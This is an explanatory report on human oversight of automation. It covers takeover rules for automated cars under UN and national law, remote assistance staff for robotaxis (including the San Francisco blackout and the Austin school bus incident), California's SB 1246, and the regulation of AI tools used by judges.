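The request to take over consists of a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Films and other entertainment on the car's own screens stop at once. Within four seconds the signals must become more intense and, if the car is moving, include a vibration. Meanwhile the car keeps driving and may slow down.

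The person can take over by deliberately steering, braking or accelerating. Holding the wheel also works, but only if the car confirms that the person is attentive, for instance by tracking their gaze. This check prevents the car from handing control to someone who grabbed the wheel in surprise while still looking at a tablet.

If the person does not respond, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request, unless a severe failure allows it to start immediately. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The original rules kept the car in its lane, while the later version lets it change lanes to stop somewhere less exposed. If a collision is imminent at any stage, the car must react by itself, with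 full braking if necessary.

At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds, and another 160 or so if it then brakes at the limit of 4 metres per second squared. If the person doesn't respond to the request, the car can therefore end up stationary in a motorway lane about 20 seconds and half a kilometre later. The big difference from Tempe is that avoiding an immediate crash doesn't depend on the person's reflexes, though the stopping car puts the traffic behind it in danger.

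### How long people need

Ten seconds seems long compared with most laboratory results. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds between the request and the driver's first real action. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took more than a second longer on average, whereas activities that left the hands free caused less delay. Drivers reacted faster in urgent situations.

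Averages are a poor guide to a safety limit because the slowest drivers are the ones at risk. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to resume control with no emergency ahead. The median takeover time was about 4.5 seconds for people who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for people who had been reading a magazine. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. Some drivers surely took longer because nothing in the simulator was urgent. But a planned handover at a motorway exit is not urgent either, so the test is a fair model of the most common kind of handover.

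The time to the first movement also understates the time a person needs to drive well. *Take Over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports a simulator experiment in which distracted drivers had either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. With five seconds, they decided faster but handled the manoeuvre worse, for example by braking more and checking the next lane less. In *Transitioning to Manual Driving Requires Additional Time after Automation Deactivation* (2018), Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues found that about 90% of heavily distracted drivers had switched the automation off within seven or eight seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds before the same share had looked at the mirror and the speedometer. In the driving studies that Wagner cited, drivers took 30 to 40 seconds to steer adequately again.

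The ten seconds in Regulation 157 are probably enough for nearly everyone to put their hands on the wheel, but too few for many distracted people to know what is around them. Ten seconds is a minimum, so carmakers can give drivers more time. Most of these results come from simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody, but that seems to matter less than one might think. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared their simulator drivers with 12 people in a real car on public roads and found a strong correlation between the two sets of takeover times. Few experiments test takeovers after hours of automated driving or after many uneventful trips.

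### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE)'s World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for every system that does the whole driving task, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. It adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement they form UN Regulation 185 (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137), and countries that apply it accept one another's approvals. Under a 1998 agreement they form Global Technical Regulation 26 (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139), which has no such mutual recognition. Thirteen countries backed the global regulation, including the United States, China and Canada, according to an AFP report in the Korea Herald.

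Reports disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month", while Francois Guichard, the UNECE official who is secretary of the responsible working party, told AFP that it would be January 2027. Guichard's date is right for Regulation 185. United Nations (2026), the formal notice to the treaty's members, bears the date 30 July 2026 and gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do so, the regulation becomes binding on 30 January 2027 for those that have not opted out. With 62 members that would take 13 objections, which is hard to imagine after a unanimous vote. The global regulation has no comparable starting date. Each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. (NHTSA is the US federal agency for road safety.)

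A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the main duties. The company must run an externally audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design to the last car on the road. It must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. It must also monitor the cars in use and report serious incidents, and the cars must record data on their driving.

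This is a different kind of rule from the ten seconds in Regulation 157. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new rules rely more on these three elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to minutes reproduced in *Information on the amendments* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. That makes sense for systems as varied as a motorway pilot and a robotaxi, but it also means that the quality of a takeover depends a good deal on what the manufacturer argues and what the approval authority accepts.

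For people in the car, the rules distinguish features that need a fallback user, who must take over on request, from features that don't. Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* reports that when a feature needs a fallback user, the car must check that this person is ready and warn them clearly and in good time. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to what the UN text calls a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. Passengers in a car without a driver's seat must at least be able to request a stop.

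Several governments already consider the handover provisions inadequate. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway submitted amendments with the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. The car would have to step up its warnings if the person did not react, and cut off its own films and games when the handover began. Regulation 157 has both rules. The person would have to be physically able to reach the controls and to have shown an appropriate response. The car would hand over gradually and could take control back if the person drove unsafely. If too little time remained for a safe handover, the car would have to stop instead of starting one. The sponsors also pointed out that the adopted text does not clearly define when a car-initiated handover begins, so it is unclear when to start counting the seconds.

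The group that will consider these proposals will hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Until then, carmakers could in theory win approval for a gentler warning sequence than Regulation 157 allows, if the authority accepted their safety case.

The rules cover remote staff in even less detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 19 references to remote functions in the text of Regulation 185. The regulation defines only one of these functions, "remote termination", which is a way to disable a car's automated features from afar. Drafters could not agree on what "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" meant. Their proposed guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, uses both terms to mean that a person helps with a tactical decision while the system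 continues to do all the driving. Britain has suggested rules on how a car must behave when expected remote help does not arrive, which was the problem during San Francisco's power cut.

### Britain, Germany and the United States

Approval rules set out what a car must be able to do, but who counts as its driver depends on national law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the most explicit on this point. Ministers may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it in order to step in. A car that needs constant supervision fails this test, so the person at the wheel remains the driver. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself.

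Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. Some features need a user-in-charge, a person in the car who is not driving but must be able to take over. In the terminology of *Fallback user* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, a fallback user on British roads is a user-in-charge. The time this person gets to take over should depend on what else they are allowed to do while the car drives itself, so a car that lets them watch films should give them longer than one that only lets them chat.

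The Act takes a similar approach but doesn't set a number of seconds. The person must be able to notice the takeover request and have enough time to prepare and take control. The car must drive safely in the meantime and cope if the person never responds. While the system drives, the user-in-charge has legal protection for how the car drives, but must still be fit and licensed to drive. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the car and deal with breakdowns and other problems.

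Little of this applies on the road yet, because the Act depends on detailed regulations. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services could start earlier, from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. Someone in Britain who buys a car with hands-free steering today is still a driver in the ordinary sense.

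Germany legislated earlier, in two steps. Since 2017 a driver has been allowed to turn away from the road while a highly automated system drives, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. The driver must take over when the car requests it, and also when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer handle the driving. This role is close to the Level 3 role in the European glossary. Unlike the British user-in-charge, the person legally remains the driver throughout.

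For cars without a driver, a 2021 law requires "technical supervision" by a human being, not a company, who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres from outside the car. If the car stops because it can't resolve a situation within its rules, it suggests a manoeuvre, and the supervisor assesses it and decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also respond to the car's reports about its own condition, switch the system off when necessary and contact the passengers if the car makes an emergency stop. Nobody has to watch the car continuously, because it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, among other qualifications.

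In the terms used earlier, the German supervisor is a gate for unusual manoeuvres and a switch for everything else. The gate works only if the supervisor looks at the suggestion before approving it, but German law does not set how many cars one person may supervise. The British Act leaves such questions to the operator's licence.

The United States has no single counterpart to either role. The federal government regulates the vehicle, and the states regulate driving, including licences, traffic rules and who counts as the driver. NHTSA issues the federal safety standards, and manufacturers certify their own cars without the prior approval that European authorities require. Many of those standards are written for cars with a human driver and the usual controls. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reports on a review of how 81 of them apply to unconventional designs. A manufacturer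 whose car cannot meet a standard can apply for an exemption, but an exemption normally covers at most 2,500 cars a year.

The states have filled the gap in different ways. Texas traffic law treats the engaged system as the car's operator, as Newly Possible notes, although tickets generally go to the owner or the company that holds the permit. Other states have their own permit schemes or have legislated very little. The person behind the wheel of the same Level 3 car could be a fallback user with defined rights in one state and simply the driver in another.

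Congress has tried several times to set a national framework for automated cars. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the full Senate never voted on its companion bill. A new SELF DRIVE Act came before a House subcommittee in early 2026. It would have required manufacturers to prepare a safety case, limited what states could regulate and raised the cap on exempted cars to 90,000 a year. NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it opened a consultation on possible chapters, including one on remote assistance and another on how the car communicates with the people in it. Comments are due by July 2027.

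The global regulation that the United States voted for in June 2026 could eventually give NHTSA a ready-made set of technical requirements. Even if the agency adopted all of it, the states would still decide whether the person in the front seat is a driver.

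## Remote staff who help driverless cars

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to answer a takeover request. When its software can't resolve a situation, someone at a desk, possibly in another state or on another continent, helps over the mobile network. In remote assistance, this person gives the car information or advice while the automated driving system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the car.

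### How a request works

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents see a car only when it sends a request.

Motional's letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who questioned the industry in 2026, describes a typical request for help. A Motional robotaxi reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. The software detects the problem, stops the car and sends the support centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent looks at the feeds from the car's exterior cameras and sensors, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked area.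 The software checks the road again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger.

At Waymo, a car's request for help goes to an available agent with the right certification. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. The car sends some of them as a precaution, even when its software could proceed with confidence. According to Waymo's letter, agents answer in seconds on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

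All seven companies that Markey questioned stressed that the car can reject bad advice. Waymo points to a video in which one of its cars delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. But a car that rejects a suggestion can also get stuck. Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* describes a passenger's video from Atlanta in which a Waymo stopped sideways across the road halfway through a three-point turn. The company's representative told the passenger that the car was "not taking my suggestion" and called in another specialist. The outlet could not verify the passenger's account.

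### Remote driving at 10 mph

Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely only as a last resort. They can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says in its letter that this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a technician or the emergency services. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

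Transmission delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and nearly 5 metres at 35 mph, so Tesla's speed limit removes much of the risk. Nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

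Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff on 3 February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that none of them would disclose how often their staff step in. May Mobility called the figure confidential and said that numbers from different companies would not be comparable. Motional instead described the kinds of request its staff receive. About 90% of these requests concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but that share has since fallen to about 6%.

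Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative because its cars resolve most of them without help, and added that requests per mile have fallen over time. This is a fair objection to publishing the raw number alone, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan. Publishing that proportion would have addressed the objection.

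The companies were more open about where their staff work, and most gave some figure for the delay.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from car to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given |
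| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 for US staff, 250 for staff abroad |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 |

Markey's office concluded that each company sets its own safety threshold because no federal rule exists. The lack of a rule matters for Tesla, which allows remote driving and gave no figure. For remote assistance, the differences between companies are probably less important than the office suggests. A person needs several seconds to look at a scene and reply, so an extra tenth of a second hardly changes how long a stationary car waits.

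Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars if the whole fleet is on the road. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and must hold a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Only staff in the United States deal with collisions and the police. Senator Markey's office objected that a foreign licence does not show that someone knows American traffic rules, and found no other company with a similar policy. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, as reported in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

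Waymo had already written in a reply published in February that its agents give advice the car can use or reject, and do not drive the car. The agents must pass checks of their driving history and criminal record, drug tests, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition.

Working conditions also vary widely. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days and then judges them partly on how long they take to resolve a request, which could favour quick answers over careful ones.

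### More questions than staff could answer

During the San Francisco power failure of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars handled dark traffic lights for about five hours before their requests for confirmation overwhelmed the remote staff. The company had begun calling some cars back at about 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power.

The backlog delayed emergency crews as well as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars in person at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power failure. *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation for California's legislature, reports that city dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold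 during one call. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had slowed both its emergency hotline and its responses to the cars.

A simple formula gives the minimum number of staff for a fleet:

agents needed = requests per minute × minutes per request

The companies keep their request rates secret, so the rates in this example are assumed. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The staff then receive 50 requests a minute, which 25 agents can handle (50 × 0.5). Now suppose the traffic lights fail and 1,000 of the cars each send a request every two minutes. The staff then receive 500 requests a minute and need 250 agents, ten times as many.

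At these minimums every agent is busy all the time, so a queue forms whenever several requests arrive together. By the standard formula for call centres, 30 agents would be comfortably enough in the first case, with about one car in five having to wait, usually for a few seconds. But the formula assumes that requests arrive independently, and in a power failure one event causes hundreds of cars to send the same request.

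In the second case, 70 agents could give 140 answers a minute, so each car would get one about every seven minutes. A car that drove for a minute and a half between requests would stand still for more than five minutes each time.

A shortage of staff may not fully explain what happened in San Francisco, though. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals that day. If each crossing had required one 30-second answer, and all had fallen in the six hours before Waymo suspended the service, the work would have occupied only about ten agents on average. The requests may have bunched together after 5 p.m., or the answers may have taken far longer than usual. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raises the possibility that requests were poorly managed. He has seen companies with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed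 capacity, which can cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone. Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking one another, so the order in which agents freed them may have mattered.

Outsiders can't answer the question because Waymo declined at the hearing to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car in service, or when it would be able to respond faster.

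Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests. Once Waymo marks a region as blacked out, cars at dark signals there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to a Waymo director quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This seems reasonable, given how many dark signals the cars crossed without trouble, but it removes the human check when the streets are most chaotic and helps only with events that Waymo has anticipated.

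Smith also questions whether a car belongs at Level 4 if it waits for advice in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not wait. Smith would arguably put such a car at Level 3, and wants SAE's standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving along East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus heading the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

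*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in which a Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four cars had passed the bus by the time an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

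Markey's office took the incident as evidence against the claim that cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither explanation seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan, and the foreign licences and slower connections are found among Waymo's staff abroad. The agent may have misread the images or answered too quickly.

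The office's claim that the car can reject advice is better supported. The software can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there. In Austin, the software sent the question because it had not resolved it, so it probably had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The companies' assurance is therefore much stronger for advice that would cause a collision than for advice that would break a traffic law.

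Waymo already knew it had a problem with school buses. Austin's school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, and NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025. On 10 December, a month before the incident, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. But in January the car stopped and moved off only after a person gave the wrong answer, so a better driving system might not have prevented the incident. Waymo could have a second agent confirm answers about school buses, much as the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a face match. That would roughly double the staff time for each of these requests.

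### California's rules

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff. A 2024 California law covered part of the problem, but its main duties did not begin until 1 July 2026.

Under that law, a company with driverless cars must keep a telephone line for the emergency services and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device through which police or firefighters nearby can reach a person within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilise the car, let the officer move it, or make it move as the officer directs. The emergency services can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes.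 A 53-minute hold would now clearly violate the law. But the 30-second limit applies only to calls from emergency staff, so a car that requests remote help at an unlit traffic light can still wait much longer.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires companies to have enough staff to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. The only exception is a wider failure of the mobile network outside the company's control. Companies must also have enough communications capacity for the most simultaneous remote sessions their own planning identifies.

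The law does not define "immediately" and leaves the company to estimate its own peak. In the staffing example, a company that planned for an ordinary hour would have 25 agents, and one that planned for a blackout would have 250.

The law is more specific about staff sent to the cars. A company must immediately send a technician when one of its cars blocks traffic or when the emergency services ask for one. If a shared fault disables a substantial number of its cars, it must tell local authorities where they are. Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each breach of these duties, and for up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. These penalties don't cover the duty to have enough remote staff, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enforces through permits. The DMV cannot renew or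 expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

### What the legislature dropped

The bill's author, Senator Dave Cortese, and its sponsor, the SEIU union, had wanted much stricter rules. An early version required one remote worker for every three passenger cars, and the version that passed the Senate required one for every five. The Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended removing the ratio, arguing that the technology would improve and that the state should first see how companies coped with the 30-second rule.

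The committee's analysis cited a study by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person supervises automated cars best when responsible for five to seven. With only three, supervisors tended to micromanage and mistake normal driving for a problem. But the people in the study watched cars continuously, whereas Waymo's agents only answer requests, so the number of cars is a poor guide to their workload. One agent for every five cars would have meant 200 agents for 1,000 cars. At the rates assumed above, that is about 24 times as many as needed in an ordinary hour but 50 fewer than needed in a blackout.

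The legislature also dropped a requirement that all remote staff hold a California licence. The committee noted that only California residents can get one and that remote assistants do not drive. Under the final law, only remote drivers must work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, so Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines. The law's opening findings state that public safety requires anyone who gives remote input to a moving car to be in the United States, but no binding section applies this to remote assistants.

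Deadlines for clearing a blocked lane were also dropped. They would have given companies five minutes if the car could still drive and 30 minutes if it needed a crew, which the committee thought unrealistic in city traffic. The DMV will instead issue guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive.

The final law also dropped a less noticed requirement that may matter more. The Senate's version would have made companies report every month how often remote staff or technicians had taken control of a car. The committee thought much of the bill's reporting duplicated existing DMV rules. Companies will have to report stalled cars and response times each quarter, but the law does not require them to publish how often their cars need remote assistance, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

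### The federal letter of July 2026

The federal government has so far relied on pressure. On 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless-car developers about "a clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions, and said it would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It threatened enforcement against companies that did not fix serious safety problems, but imposed no new duties in the letter.

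NHTSA treated the problem as one for the cars' own technology to solve and did not mention remote staff. This approach makes sense for a car that fails to recognise a fire scene, since a car that detects nothing unusual sends no request for help. However, it would have done little to help the dispatchers on hold in San Francisco.

Two proposals in Congress would fill more of the gap. Markey announced a bill on where remote staff may work, how long the delay may be, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. In August 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and a federal standard for how driverless cars must support emergency crews. Mullin's bill is unlikely to advance in this Congress, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*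 (2026).

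## What judges may delegate to a machine

Remote staff advise driverless cars, which keep control of their own driving. In court, software advises a judge, who keeps control, at least formally. How much the judge still has to do depends on the tool. A judge given a machine-made transcript must still decide the whole case, but one given a machine-written judgment may do little more than sign it.

### From the transcript to the proposed ruling

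The AI tools least involved in a judge's ruling handle paperwork. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story. People without lawyers filed 49% of that court's appeals in 2025, often by hand.

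Research tools find statutes and earlier cases. Drafting tools summarise the file or write parts of a judgment. Risk scores come closer to the ruling, since a judge may use one to decide on bail or the length of a sentence. Systems that propose an outcome come closest. In the master's thesis *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, Deputat (2025) describes a judge who approves a machine's draft as "on the loop". By the definitions used here, that judge is in the loop, because nothing takes effect without the judge's approval, but Deputat's label does capture the change from writing a decision to checking one.

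Research is the most common use of AI among US federal judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 judges and received 112 replies. Over 60% of respondents had used AI in their work at least once, but only 22.4% used it weekly or daily, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower.

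The EU's AI Act falls somewhere in the middle of this range. Its Annex III entry on court tools, point 8(a), uses "and" to join researching facts and law to applying the law in a case (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). But the European Commission's help service for the Act treats either task as enough to make a tool high-risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Administration of justice and democratic processes*). *Recital 61*, part of the Act's preamble, excludes purely administrative work and states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties by themselves.

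The table follows the Service Desk's examples, except for risk scores, which the Act mostly deals with under law enforcement.

| Tool | Status under the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| Transcribing hearings, assigning cases by workload, removing names from judgments | Not high-risk |
| Searching a case-law database, sorting new claims by type | Exempt as a narrow procedural or preparatory task |
| Choosing precedents for the facts of a case and suggesting how they apply | High-risk |
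| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending | High-risk, or banned in some cases |
| Proposing a decision in a small claim | High-risk |

These classifications depend on what the provider intends the system to do, not on how much damage an error could cause. A mistake in a witness's transcribed answer could decide a case, yet transcription is outside the category because the software doesn't evaluate anything. Software that builds a chronology from the evidence is also outside it, which is harder to accept. If two documents give different dates for a meeting, the software must pick one or show both. If it picks one, a judge who works from the chronology may never notice the conflict.

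Some tools are exempt only because of when the judge uses them. A program that compares a finished draft judgment with the case file and lists factual points the draft missed only improves work a person has completed. It would lose the exemption if it also suggested how to address those points. Providers also can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into harmless parts. The Service Desk assesses a package that extracts facts, finds similar cases and suggests wording for the ruling as one high-risk system, although software that only extracted the facts could be exempt.

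Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A risk score that draws on a defendant's actual convictions probably falls outside the ban. The more a score relies instead on questions about attitudes, friends and family, the closer it comes to being banned.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT fit the scheme badly because their makers do not sell them as tools for judges. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, so a court that adopted a chatbot to draft judgments might have to meet all of them. It is much less clear what follows when one law clerk does the same thing without telling anyone.

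### Why the judge has to be a person

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law", and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is similar. Neither explicitly requires the tribunal to be human, presumably because nobody thought it necessary, so lawyers derive the requirement from the rest of the wording.

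Independence means that neither the government nor a party to the case controls the decision. If a justice ministry buys and configures the software that decides cases, it could alter thousands of rulings by changing one setting, without pressuring any judge. A private supplier could do the same. In a 2020 case about judicial appointments in Iceland, the European Court of Human Rights said that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. Software might pass a test of competence, but it is unclear what integrity would mean for it. The court was considering human candidates, so applying its requirement to software is an argument by analogy.

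The Strasbourg court also requires judges to give reasons, so that the parties can see that someone considered their arguments and can decide whether to appeal. A language model can write fluent reasons, but those reasons may not describe how it reached the outcome. Human judges also sometimes reach a conclusion first and find the reasons later, but a judge who signs the reasons accepts responsibility for them and is expected to have read the file.

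French law goes further for court decisions that involve assessing a person's behaviour. Article 47 of the French data protection act prohibits basing these decisions on automated processing of personal data that is meant to evaluate aspects of the person's personality. The article's general rule for other decisions with legal effects prohibits only those based *solely* on automated processing. The rule for courts omits that word, so a judge's involvement does not make such a decision lawful. A French judge who based a sentence on a score like that of COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, would break the law even after examining the score carefully. The rule does not cover research or drafting tools, and it is unclear whether it covers a judge who reads a score but bases the sentence on other grounds.

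The EU's rule for criminal justice, Article 11 of Directive 2016/680, is weaker because its limits on solely automated decisions rarely affect a judge's sentence. But it also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, whether or not a judge was involved. Data protection regulators have no power over courts acting in their judicial role, so a defendant would have to raise either point on appeal.

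### Instructions to judges

Most judges get their practical instructions on AI from guidance, which varies widely in legal force. China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI to the lower courts in December 2022. Colombia's Constitutional Court addressed AI in ruling T-323 of August 2024, and Brazil's National Council of Justice, which administers and disciplines the courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The US federal judiciary circulated interim guidance in July 2025, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described in a letter to the Senate.

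The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has published two documents for judges in England and Wales, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) and *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In December 2025, UNESCO published guidelines with 15 principles for courts worldwide (Rath, 2025).

| Guidance | Main limit | Disclosure | Enforcement |
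| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO | AI should not replace human judgment | Courts should be open about their use of AI | None, unless a country adopts the guidelines |
| England and Wales | AI must not determine the outcome of a case | No general duty | The judiciary itself, and appeal courts |
| US federal courts | A caution against delegating core functions such as deciding cases | Judges should consider it | Individual courts, and appeal courts |
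| China | AI may not replace the judge, however advanced it becomes | Courts must explain a tool's functions and limits | The court hierarchy |
| Brazil | No tools without human review, and no crime prediction from personality or behaviour as grounds for a ruling | Optional in the ruling, but the court's system must log the use | The National Council of Justice |
| Colombia | AI may not replace the judge in weighing evidence, reasoning or deciding | Judges must make clear how they used it | The Constitutional Court, and the judiciary's governing council |

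UNESCO's guidelines do not bind judges, but a country can adopt them as binding law. Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted rules in line with them, and Paraguayan courts must disclose when AI influences a case, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*.

The English guidance makes judges personally responsible for whatever they publish in their own name and states that they "must always read the underlying documents". Judges need not mention AI because they do not generally have to describe how they prepared a judgment. This is consistent with how English courts treat help from a judicial assistant, but it leaves a losing party with no way to know that AI was used and might need checking. By contrast, guidelines from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the human rights convention, require transparency about the use of generative AI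 in drafting court decisions.

The position statement of October 2026 requires judges to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and to use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have no web access (Rose, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, 2026). All oversight of new tools goes through a steering group under the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss (Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026).

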